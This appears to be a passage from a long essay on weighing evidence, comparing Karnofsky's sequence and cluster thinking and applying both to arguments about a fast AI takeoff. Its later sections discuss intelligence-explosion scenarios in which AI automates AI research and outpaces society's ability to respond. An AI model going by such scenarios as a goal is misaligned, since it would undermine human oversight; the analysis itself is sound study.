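The less varied evidence is stronger here because a second positive report from the same instrument is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. An instrument that reports at random would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the chance that this one is reliable rises from 38% after one report to 76% after two. With separate instruments, each one's chance of being reliable reaches only 46%. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report, two instruments provide stronger evidence than one whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half. So this particular exception can't arise if an instrument has at least a 50% chance of being reliable.

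Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable instruments behave randomly, and instead modelled them as biased, always giving a positive report or always a negative one. In his model, a second positive report from the same instrument is no evidence that it works, and two fully independent instruments always do better than one. His model seems closer to how arguments about AI reach people. A friend who favours one side will keep passing on arguments for that side, so his consistency is no sign that he is reliable.

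Biased sources create another exception. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, gives an example in which a source has a 75% chance of being reliable and the hypothesis again starts at 50%. The hypothesis has several testable consequences, each with a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A first positive report raises the hypothesis to 79%, but a second from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%. Each consequence is fairly unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports suggest bias. The chance that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. The sixth argument in the earlier calculation lowered the claim's probability for the same reason.

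If the source had reported on the first consequence again, the hypothesis would have stayed at 79%. But testing a different consequence is better in most cases. It does worse in 28% of the model's possible settings when the reports share a source, and in 18% when their sources are independent. Claveau and Grenier call the thesis an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

Philosophers still disagree about how common the exceptions are. Claveau also found cases in which making two sources more independent weakened the support they gave. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argued that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent and that these cases disappear with a simpler measure. The exceptions that Bovens and Hartmann found remain. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) reports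 exceptions when even reliable instruments can make mistakes. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, found more for people who express their uncertainty as a range of probabilities. These exceptions don't make a single source generally preferable. Someone who adds a new kind of evidence will usually learn more, but should still ask whether its agreement with the rest is suspicious.

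Bovens and Hartmann also considered cases where the same theory supplies both a hypothesis and the reasons for trusting the instrument that tests it. The fear that the two belong to "the same deceitful family", each making the other look better, is justified for hypotheses that were already probable but not for many improbable ones. Suppose the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, the instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 20% of the time. If the two are independent, a positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 15%. If the hypothesis is true exactly when the instrument is reliable, the probability rises to 36%, because a true hypothesis then guarantees a positive report. With starting chances of 80%, it rises to 99% if the two are independent and 95% if they are linked in this way.

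### Shared assumptions about AI takeoff

Tom doubted a fast takeoff because of the record of economic growth, the opinions of experts and the failure of earlier tool-builders such as Engelbart's team to get far ahead. These reasons may overlap, since some of the experts may expect slow progress because they know the growth record, or because they have listened to one another. Hanson also used the same few economic transitions both to predict how fast the next economy would grow and to argue that early adopters gain less of an advantage each time, so a mistake about the transition to farming or industry could weaken both points.

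Tom's evidence may also have a common source in the strict sense, because humans did the inventing in every past case he can cite. If a fast takeoff depends on AI taking over that work, the growth record and Engelbart's career would have looked much the same whether or not such a takeoff was coming, so their likelihood ratios would be close to 1. Hanson answered that many new factors had appeared over the last few million years and very few had permanently sped up growth. This is a reason to give the record some weight, but Tom can count it only once, not again for each historical example.

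The considerations in favour of a fast takeoff overlap at least as much. Yudkowsky pointed to the origin of life, the rise of humans, the effect of faster minds on chip design and the feedback from an AI redesigning itself. The last three all rely on the assumption that progress is limited mainly by the quality or speed of thinking. If progress depends more on slow experiments, or on small insights from a large community, all three are weaker. The case for a fast takeoff also comes largely from Yudkowsky, and many people encountered it on the blog he shared with Hanson or on LessWrong. Someone whose friends there all expect a fast takeoff therefore has less evidence than if each friend had reached that view independently.

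One rough correction is to group the arguments that share an assumption and count each group as one argument. If six arguments with a ratio of 2 fall into two groups of three, the combined ratio is 4 instead of 64, and a claim that started at 20% rises to 50% instead of 94%. If the arguments in a group are partly independent, this correction is too large, and the right figure lies between the two. Ruth and Tom then only have to estimate how much each argument would still be worth if the shared assumption were false.

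### When one strong argument should win

A strong argument can outweigh a list of weak ones even if the weak ones are independent. Suppose six signs, such as a dark office and an unanswered email, suggest that a colleague is on holiday, and each has a ratio of 2. Then you see someone who looks just like her at the coffee machine, which is 1,000 times more likely if she is not on holiday. Starting from even odds, the odds that she is away are now 64 to 1,000, or about 6%. It would take ten independent signs with a ratio of 2 to balance the sighting. If the signs had a 5% chance of a common source, no number of them would be enough, because their combined ratio could never get much above 6.

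Arguments about the future of AI rarely have a ratio of 1,000, which would require an equally convincing argument to turn up less than once in a thousand cases where the conclusion is false. If clever people can produce one for a false conclusion one time in twenty, the ratio is at most 20, however compelling each step seems. The chance of a hidden mistake therefore limits the strength of a single argument, much as the chance of a hidden common source limits the strength of a list. An argument with a ratio of 20 would be weaker evidence than six independent considerations with a ratio of 2 each, but stronger than the same six if they had a 5% chance of a common source.

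## How does cluster thinking differ from sequence thinking?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, also thought that the chance of a hidden mistake should limit how much an argument counts. In June 2014 he applied this idea to charitable giving in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, an essay on GiveWell's blog. He sometimes gave an argument little weight even when he found no mistake in it, and he wanted to explain why this was reasonable and what would change his mind.

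*Sequence thinking* uses a single model of the world. You break a decision into questions, make your best guess at each, and accept whatever the guesses together imply. *Cluster thinking* uses several models, or perspectives. You work out which decision each one favours and weigh the results, limiting the influence of perspectives you are unsure about. A perspective can be a detailed calculation, or just the observation that a plan resembles others that went badly. Karnofsky listed Sinick's idea of relying on many weak arguments and Muehlhauser's model combination among the ideas that overlapped with his own.

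### The vaccine charity and the space charity

Karnofsky imagines one charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and another that does basic research to make it more likely that people eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. For the vaccine charity, she divides the reduction in a child's risk of death by the cost of a vaccination. She halves the result in case the evidence is too optimistic, and halves it again in case the charity is badly run.

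For the space charity, she guesses how much a year's spending raises the chance of colonisation and how many lives colonisation would be worth. She then cuts the result by 95% because these guesses are speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and by another 95% because charities like it have a better record.

These cuts divide the vaccine estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000, so the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she first estimated one life saved per $1,000 for vaccines and one per $0.01 for space research. After the cuts, saving a life costs $4,000 through the vaccine charity and $80 through the space charity.

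A cluster thinker does the same calculations. He treats the vaccine estimate as a major point for the vaccine charity, because it is favourable and probably not badly wrong, and the space estimate as a minor point for the space charity, because it could easily be wrong. Organisational quality, expert opinion and the record of similar charities all favour vaccines, and he is fairly confident in each, so he chooses the vaccine charity.

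Both people consider the same factors and differ only in how they weigh them. The sequence thinker turns expert opinion into a number and multiplies by it, so a large enough space estimate can outweigh any amount of expert doubt. The cluster thinker treats expert opinion as a separate reason that the space estimate cannot cancel, however large it is.

### Robustness and its uses

A perspective's weight depends on its *robustness*, which is roughly the chance that its conclusion would stay the same if you learned more or improved the model. Robustness differs from precision. You might be unable to guess a piano's weight to within 50 kilograms and still be right that you can't carry it upstairs. The space estimate could have three decimal places, but one new fact about space travel might change it a thousandfold.

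*Sandboxing* means capping the influence of an uncertain argument, however high the stakes would be if it were right. In Karnofsky's example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty should count for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Sandboxing a claim doesn't mean treating it as improbable. The cap applies whichever conclusion the argument supports, and it is removed if the argument becomes robust enough. Since expert opinion and past trends are often wrong too, a very robust calculation will decide the matter in both cluster and sequence thinking.

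Cluster thinkers often add *regression to normality*, which means requiring more robust support for conclusions with stranger implications. One way to do this is to include "conventional wisdom is right" among the perspectives they weigh.

Karnofsky claimed that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which he distinguished from more accurate beliefs. Someone can choose the vaccine charity without any opinion on how likely space colonisation is. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014), a technical supplement to the essay, gives a clearer example. If somebody offers you Apple shares at half the market price, you can be confident that buying them is a good idea without knowing how likely the price is to reach any particular level.

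Ruth and Tom disagree about how likely a fast AI takeoff is. Capping the influence of Ruth's argument might help a donor decide where to give, but it would not show that a fast takeoff is unlikely.

### Why he expected better decisions

A single bad step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky's example is Hanson's estimate of the chance that someone cryonically frozen after death will live again. Hanson listed ten conditions for revival as a computer simulation, such as civilisation surviving and somebody being willing to pay. He gave nine of them an 80% chance and one a 50% chance, which multiply to about 7%. If one of the 80% conditions really had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the result would be about one in a million.

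A reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, put different numbers on the same ten conditions. The reader's numbers multiply to about 1 in 7 million, mainly because the reader was far more pessimistic than Hanson about four of the conditions. For example, Hanson gave a 50% chance that science would produce workable models of brain cells, and the reader gave 0.1%. The reader then reported the total as around one in a billion, which was more than a hundred times too low.

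Smaller disagreements also compound when probabilities are multiplied. In 1989 Steven Harris gave an optimistic and a pessimistic probability for each of thirteen conditions of his own. The two never differed by more than a factor of three, but the overall probabilities were about 1 in 7 and 1 in 435.

Karnofsky thought such errors usually make an unusual plan look better than it is, because people overlook conditions the plan needs. They can also make it look worse. For example, Hanson's list leaves out repairing the frozen brain itself, which would not require a simulation. Sometimes a single step should also decide the conclusion. If a necessary condition really has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being met, it is a mistake to use a method that barely responds to this.

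He next argued that successful prediction systems combine several models. He quoted the election forecaster Nate Silver, who worries when his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'. If one part of a forecasting program gave an answer 10 billion times larger than the others, its programmers would suspect a bug. This is a good reason to distrust extreme results, but election forecasters can compare their models with past elections to learn how much to trust each. Donors choosing between vaccines and space research have no comparable record.

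Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has thought of an argument that jumping from a height would do a great deal of good. She could reduce her estimate to allow for being drunk, but she would be guessing the reduction with the same impaired judgement. A fixed limit on what strange arguments can justify would protect her better. He warns that people can easily overestimate how rational they are compared with others, and thinks nearly everyone should be wary when considering a strange action that could have large consequences.

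The example supports firm rules about dangerous actions, especially rules chosen while sober. It gives less support to cluster thinking in general, because a cluster thinker has to judge how robust each perspective is, and a drunk person can get that wrong too. Karnofsky accepted a similar point about political fanatics, who may greatly overestimate how robust their ideology is.

Another argument for cluster thinking concerns effects that nobody has thought of, which Karnofsky expected to make up most of a donation's impact. A list of foreseen outcomes leaves these out, but experts' opinions may indicate which way the missing arguments would point, and following ordinary morality has often turned out well for reasons nobody predicted. This is plausible for familiar kinds of action but less convincing for actions unlike any that experts or ordinary morality have dealt with.

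He also argued that people with a surprising opinion on a subject they have barely studied should usually assume that experts know better, just as an amateur should who thinks she has spotted a bargain on the stock market. And he thought sequence thinkers settle on one cause too early. Their estimates tend to depend on a few numbers that are very hard to learn more about, such as the value of space colonisation. He admitted that he had trouble finding convincing examples of this.

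### What sequence thinking is good for

Even so, Karnofsky believed the world needed more sequence thinking more than it needed more cluster thinking. He thought most people defer to convention far too much, and sequence thinking lets someone follow an idea without being stopped by what experts or tradition suggest. He had at first resisted several ideas he later thought extremely important, including some people's views about the most worrying global catastrophes. They had looked like naive chains of logic, but he later learned that their supporters had researched the steps more thoroughly than he had realised.

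Sequence thinking is also easier to discuss. Someone who writes out each step lets others see which one they disagree with, while a cluster thinker may rely on personal experience that she can't easily describe. Karnofsky thought GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life had probably been more useful for provoking such discussion than for ranking charities.

He also associated sequence thinking with deeper understanding. In his experience, people who rely on it start with naive questions and poor judgement about an unfamiliar subject, but eventually understand the subject better than people who rely on cluster thinking. The latter start with reasonable opinions but improve less. He counted the ability to predict well in "radically unfamiliar contexts" as part of this understanding. This concession is important to the dispute about AI because Yudkowsky argued against outside views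 on the grounds that self-improving AI would be such a context.

Karnofsky used sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to choose between actions. He made an exception for promising new ideas. He thought these were usually flawed but worth some investment if acting on them would help people test and improve them. He had started GiveWell this way, expecting many of its founders' theories about how to influence donors to be wrong.

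Karnofsky also explained how to argue with a cluster thinker who finds no fault in your reasoning but gives it little weight. Making the argument's steps more certain will help, and so will finding unrelated reasons for the same conclusion, but repeating the argument won't. For example, the basic argument for giving to poor countries is that people there are much poorer and help costs less. He took it more seriously after learning that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox.

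Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on the essay at length, added that when models strongly disagree, people should recheck the assumptions behind each. This may be more useful than either style alone, because it uses the disagreement to look for a mistake.

### The formula

The technical supplement compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays $100 if a business you know little about goes public, which you guess has a 50% chance of happening. Both bets have expected winnings of $50, but Karnofsky thought the estimate for the business should carry less weight.

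For each model i, he calls its estimate of an action's value eᵢ and its uncertainty uᵢ. The uncertainty is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the estimates you might reach if you corrected the model and added whatever it leaves out. If these possible estimates follow bell curves, and the errors in different models are uncorrelated, then:

combined estimate = Σ(eᵢ / uᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

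This is a weighted average in which doubling a model's uncertainty cuts its weight to a quarter. Suppose each bet costs $30 to enter, so its expected profit is $20. Your poor record as an investor suggests that you will lose $10, with an uncertainty of 20. If the uncertainty about the coin is 1 and the uncertainty about the business is 100, the combined estimates are a profit of about $20 on the coin and a loss of about $9 on the business, so only the coin is worth betting on.

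The formula limits the effect of an extravagant claim only if the uncertainty grows along with the claim. Suppose an ordinary perspective values a donation at 10, with an uncertainty of 10. Combining this with a speculative estimate of 1,000, with an uncertainty of 1,000, gives 10.1. Raising both speculative figures to a million lowers the result to 10.0. But an estimate of a million with an uncertainty of only 1,000 gives about 110.

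Karnofsky thought the most extravagant claims come with enormous uncertainty. Someone who guesses that a donation has a one in a million chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives would calculate that it saves 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. Karnofsky objected that people often choose "one in a million" only because they don't feel sure enough to go lower, and then become certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. He would refuse to give $1 to a stranger who promised to save a vast number of lives, N, but would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving them.

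Independent arguments for a claim strengthen one another, as in Sinick's approach, but averaging six estimates of 67% still gives 67%. The averaging formula therefore suits several measurements of the same quantity better than several pieces of evidence for a claim.

### Objections to the formula

Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, gave a counterexample in the comments. One model estimates the value of a bet at 1,000, with an uncertainty of 10, and another estimates it at 10,000, with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives:

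(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11 ÷ 0.0101 ≈ 1,089

Beckstead thought the answer should be much closer to 10,000, because the second model implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Karnofsky replied that the first model gives an even higher probability that the value is not far above 1,000. He suggested that the result seems wrong because the two models' ranges barely overlap, which is strange.

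The strangeness seems to favour Beckstead. The two estimates are about 90 standard deviations apart, which would almost never happen if both uncertainties were right. Cotton-Barratt said that one of the models must be badly wrong. The formula doesn't account for this possibility, and gives the second model about 1% of the weight only because it is less precise.

Beckstead suggested averaging the models' estimates, weighting each by the probability that its model is correct. At even odds, this gives 5,500. Karnofsky agreed that this would be right if exactly one model were correct, but he had in mind overlapping ways of looking at the same problem. The disagreement matters for sandboxing because a large enough estimate can still dominate under Beckstead's method. A model with a 1% chance of being correct and an estimate of a million, for example, adds 10,000 to the average.

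The choice of weights also matters in real decisions. *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses an attempt to improve GiveWell's estimates of the benefits of water programmes by combining two models. For one programme, giving three quarters of the weight to the less variable model, which used indirect evidence, produced an estimate about 20% below GiveWell's earlier one. Different weights could have put the estimate about 50% below or 40% above GiveWell's.

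Cotton-Barratt's criticisms were more technical. He noticed that the supplement's main example gave medians but called them expected values. In Karnofsky (2014), *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, Alice considers investing $1,000 in a friend's plan for a new smartphone operating system. She estimates that the investment will be worth $20,000 in five years, but this relies on a guess that the company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $20 billion. She thinks a better guess could put the value anywhere from $20 to $20 million. The estimate is about $1,454 based on the record of similar investors, and $500 based on the opinions of two friends.

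Karnofsky combined these three models and then changed Alice's own calculation in two ways. He later supplied the means:

| Alice's own calculation | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $960 | $5,289 |
| Wildly more optimistic and more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt thought the wildly optimistic version had more than doubled the mean, but he seems to have misread the figures, since the more robust version did that. The means therefore support Karnofsky's claim that robustness matters more here than the size of the estimate. But the choice between median and mean also matters. The original median implies that Alice would lose $40, and the mean implies that she would make more than five times her money. Karnofsky noted in a disclaimer that the means were unrealistically high because his distributions allowed such extreme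 outcomes.

Another criticism was about how Karnofsky combined the curves. Multiplying them would count any new information once for every model that already included it. He avoided this by using their geometric mean, which multiplies the heights of the n curves and takes the nth root. But he had also claimed that an almost flat curve, from a nearly useless model, would have almost no effect. Cotton-Barratt showed that this is false for the geometric mean. Combining a flat curve with one other model's curve takes the square root of that curve and spreads it out. If that curve has a long tail of very high values, the mean of the combined curve can rise without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who had designed the example, said they had originally multiplied the curves and forgotten to change the claim. Karnofsky conceded that the geometric mean could fail in some cases.

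Near-duplicate models can also skew the average. If one model estimates 100 and another estimates 0, with equal uncertainty, the average is 50. Adding a slight variation of the first model, which also estimates 100, raises the average to 67, although nobody has learned much. Karnofsky agreed that people should keep track of how much their models depend on each other. He said his simplified model wrongly assumed independence and so exaggerated how much robustness each extra model adds. He later clarified that multiplying the curves assumes independence, whereas taking their geometric mean assumes high dependence.

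The difference is large. If four models all estimate 100 with an uncertainty of 20, multiplying their curves reduces the uncertainty to 10, while the geometric mean leaves it at 20, as if the last three models had added nothing. Colin Rust, another commenter, supplied a version of the formula for cases in between. If V is the table of covariances, which record how strongly the models' errors move together, and Wᵢⱼ are the entries of its inverse, then:

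combined estimate = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼeⱼ ÷ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ

If the errors of the two similar models in the previous example have a correlation of 0.95, the estimate comes back down from 67 to about 51, but someone still has to estimate that correlation.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by another former GiveWell analyst, supports using several models but objects to calling Karnofsky's method Bayesian. A Bayesian method updates stated probabilities by the rules of probability theory. Anyone who can state her starting probabilities can do the calculation, however she arrived at them. Karnofsky thought people could rarely do it sensibly, which suggests to the analyst that his intuitions were not really probabilities. The analyst considers the method closer to ordinary critical thinking. This seems a fair description of how Karnofsky used it, since he never intended the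 formula as a practical tool.

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published almost ten years later in December 2023, says that staff consider expert opinion and track records alongside their calculations but still have no consistent way to choose the weights. They also make sceptical adjustments inside the calculations, which is closer to sequence thinking. For instance, they count only 13% of the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income. They find it easier to judge whether one such adjustment is plausible than to judge a charity's overall cost-effectiveness, but they cannot check the adjustment because nobody observes the true effect.

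### The nuclear meltdown and the problem of rationalisation

Beckstead also worried that cluster thinking could ignore an uncertain argument when it matters most. Suppose that refusing to do something would be weird, rude and against company policy, but you can imagine how doing it would cause a nuclear meltdown. The reasons for going ahead are more certain, but Beckstead wanted a method that would let you refuse. Similarly, he worried that cluster thinking might rate an opera charity with excellent staff and transparent accounts too highly compared with an average vaccination charity.

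Karnofsky answered that an extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, however high the stakes, but a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high. This deals with the opera charity fairly well, since we can be reasonably sure that vaccines matter more. It helps with the meltdown only if the danger is at least moderately certain, and "I can imagine a way" may not be enough. A better answer is in the supplement, where Karnofsky says he believes in taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of. A cluster thinker could count that rule as a separate and more robust reason to refuse. Robert Wiblin made the related objection that cluster thinking may fail most badly when the stakes are highest.

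Karnofsky, like Sinick, had suggested that someone who gives one unconvincing reason may have many others. Helen Toner pointed out that this looks very similar to rationalisation, in which a person whose argument fails produces another, and asked how to tell the difference. Karnofsky said it was often hard, and that he made mistakes in both directions. While unsure, he gave the person's view an intermediate weight. He wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people who seemed credible for other reasons.

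Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. If he had ten arguments and somebody refuted one, he might tell himself that he still had nine. He thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the others whenever one fails badly. Karnofsky agreed that this was a danger but said sequence thinkers can rationalise too, though their reasoning is easier for critics to check.

We can partly test whether someone's confidence rests on many independent arguments by seeing whether it falls when some of them fail. In the earlier example, six arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raised the probability of a claim from 20% to 94%. If one of them turns out to be worthless, the probability should fall to 89%, and if three do, to 67%. Someone who loses three of her six arguments and remains just as confident is probably rationalising, or was relying on something else from the start.

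## How does each style judge the causal argument for fast takeoff?

Ruth's argument for a fast takeoff has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Better AI speeds that research up further.
3. The returns on research do not fall off too quickly.
4. Computing power and experiments do not hold the research back.
5. The gain stays with one project or a few.
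6. Society cannot adjust in time.

The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design even better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this as a question about returns, asking how much more ability an AI gains by applying its current ability to improving itself.

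He illustrated the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which left plenty of time to shut it down. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With no delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

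If an AI's k is below 1, its self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, growth speeds up across the whole economy, roughly as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky's foom requires a k well above 1 and very short delays between improvements.

### The case for and against each step

An AI would not have to outdo every human researcher to start the loop. As Yudkowsky noted, natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, but it produced human intelligence. The main doubt is that research requires not only writing code but also choosing which questions to pursue and judging unclear results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go five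 times as fast, and further improvements to the AI could not speed up the part that people do.

To show why better AI might further speed up research, Yudkowsky supposed that human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe this would literally happen, because physical limits would get in the way, but he thought it showed the direction of the change. He also expected better-designed minds to matter more than faster ones, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human researcher's work.

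Hanson had modelled an economy of copied human minds, with many more workers but no smarter ones. Yudkowsky complained that this left out nearly everything interesting. Hanson replied that all models leave out important factors, and that he did not think the ones he had omitted were negligible. In *Foom Debate, Again* he added that we should keep relying on well-tested categories from growth economics until we see AI substantially improving itself.

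Even if AI speeds up research, the returns could shrink so quickly that the feedback loop dies out. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power raises its rating by only about the same amount. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. As evidence against such rapidly shrinking returns, he observed that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Better software also let the chess program Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above that of IBM's Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power.

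The evolutionary evidence is hard to interpret because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the period, which could have hidden falling returns.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, expressed this step as a single number, r. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling their efficiency doubles the rate at which they do it. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months:

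| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 20 months |

Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden later guessed that, once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of getting more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of getting more than ten years' worth.

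Ruth next has to defend the table's assumption that research needs no extra computing power. Yudkowsky expected an AI to look for improvements it could make on hardware it already had or could rent, because rapid gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the returns are reinvested, so an AI would have little reason to wait for a new chip factory. But testing an idea about AI often means training a model, which takes computing power however clever the researcher is.

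Economists ask how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from data on four AI developers. The basic version of their model implied that researchers could make up for it, but a version that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models implied that they could not, so the data available then did not settle the question.

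Yudkowsky compared countries with species to judge whether one AI project would keep its gains to itself. China was growing faster than Australia partly because it could cheaply import knowledge from others. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that made humans smarter, so they fell further behind. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like species, because their designs would differ too much for them to trade improvements and the leaders would keep secrets. He also thought returns could be so high that a seven-day lead would become unbeatable. Hanson expected designs to become more alike and projects to sell their improvements to one another. The progress of open-source chess programs had moved Yudkowsky some way towards Hanson's view. Hanson later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, that recent machine learning systems seem fairly close to one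 another in ability and are improving gradually.

Ruth needs this step for a local takeoff, but not for a fast one. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could be left behind even if AIs everywhere shared every improvement, because humans cannot easily install a better AI algorithm in their own brains.

The final step depends on how quickly institutions can act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions quickly, such as how to handle new weapons. The best reason for doubt is that people can foresee some of this, and could slow the research down or use AI to help them decide.

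### Multiplying the steps

If Ruth gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If she gives each a 95% chance, the chance that all six hold is 74%. Without the step about one project or a few, the figures are 33% and 77%.

The result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Few people could explain why they are 80% rather than 95% sure that returns will not fall off too quickly, but a difference of this size at every step is enough to change whether someone expects a fast takeoff or thinks it unlikely. People also disagree about whether multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes a conclusion look less likely than it is.

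The method does show which steps matter most. If Ruth is 95% sure of each of five steps but only 40% sure that computing power will not hold research back, her total is 31%. Studying computing power would therefore be more useful to her than collecting evidence about the other steps.

### Weighing several perspectives

Tom treats Ruth's whole argument as one perspective among five. These numbers are invented to show how the method works:

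| Perspective | Chance of a fast takeoff | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's causal argument | 70% | 1 |
| History of economic growth | 5% | 3 |
| Past technologies | 10% | 3 |
| Expert opinion | 20% | 2 |
| Current measurements of AI research | 40% | 2 |

Tom's weighted average is 21%. If Ruth improves her argument until it supports a 95% chance, his average rises by only about two points, to 24% after rounding. If she instead persuades him that the argument is robust enough for a weight of 4, his average rises to 32%, even though the argument still supports only 70%. This fits Karnofsky's advice to make the steps more certain instead of repeating the argument.

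Tom's weights are as hard to defend as Ruth's probabilities. Economic growth and past technologies together get more than half the total weight, but people did the inventing in both, so they may be largely the same evidence. If Tom counts them as one perspective with a 7.5% chance and a weight of 3, his average rises from 21% to 27%. That is a bigger change than Ruth got by raising her own figure to 95%.

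### Allowing for a flawed argument

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a rule in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that helps to compare the two scores. They were writing about arguments that some disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the physicists' case that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. An argument of this kind gives the probability of an outcome X only if the argument A is sound. The full probability is:

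P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. If disaster would have a one in 10,000 chance of happening when the argument is mistaken, the total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Experts do make such mistakes. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

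The same rule applies to Ruth's argument. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 70% if her argument is sound. If it isn't, Tom can use the average of his other four perspectives, which is 16.5%. If the argument has an even chance of being sound, the total is (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.165 × 0.5), or 43%. Tom's original 21% would require the argument to have only a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being sound, which is the same as its share of the weights.

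Tom might not have meant his weights as probabilities, and Karnofsky did not mean his that way. But converting the weights to probabilities makes Tom's assumption easier to see. Someone who can't find a mistake in an argument needs a good reason to think it is 91% likely to be unsound. One such reason would be that most equally convincing arguments about unprecedented events have turned out to be wrong.

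The rule also limits Tom's confidence in his own evidence. If he relied only on the growth record, he would put the chance of a fast takeoff at 5%. But if there is a 30% chance that the record is irrelevant because AI will be doing the inventing, and a fast takeoff is 50% likely in that case, the total rises to 18.5%, with 15 percentage points coming from the possibility that the record is irrelevant.

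### The lists of 2018

In February 2018, two pieces of work replaced the single causal argument with separate considerations. In one, the essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely than not, mainly because before anyone builds an extremely useful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already speeding up the economy.

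Christiano then went through the arguments for a fast takeoff one at a time. A common one is that humans achieved far more than chimpanzees after a fairly small change in their brains, so a small improvement in AI might also have enormous effects. He answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI researchers work directly on making AI useful. He therefore expected them to leave fewer easy gains for someone to find all at once.

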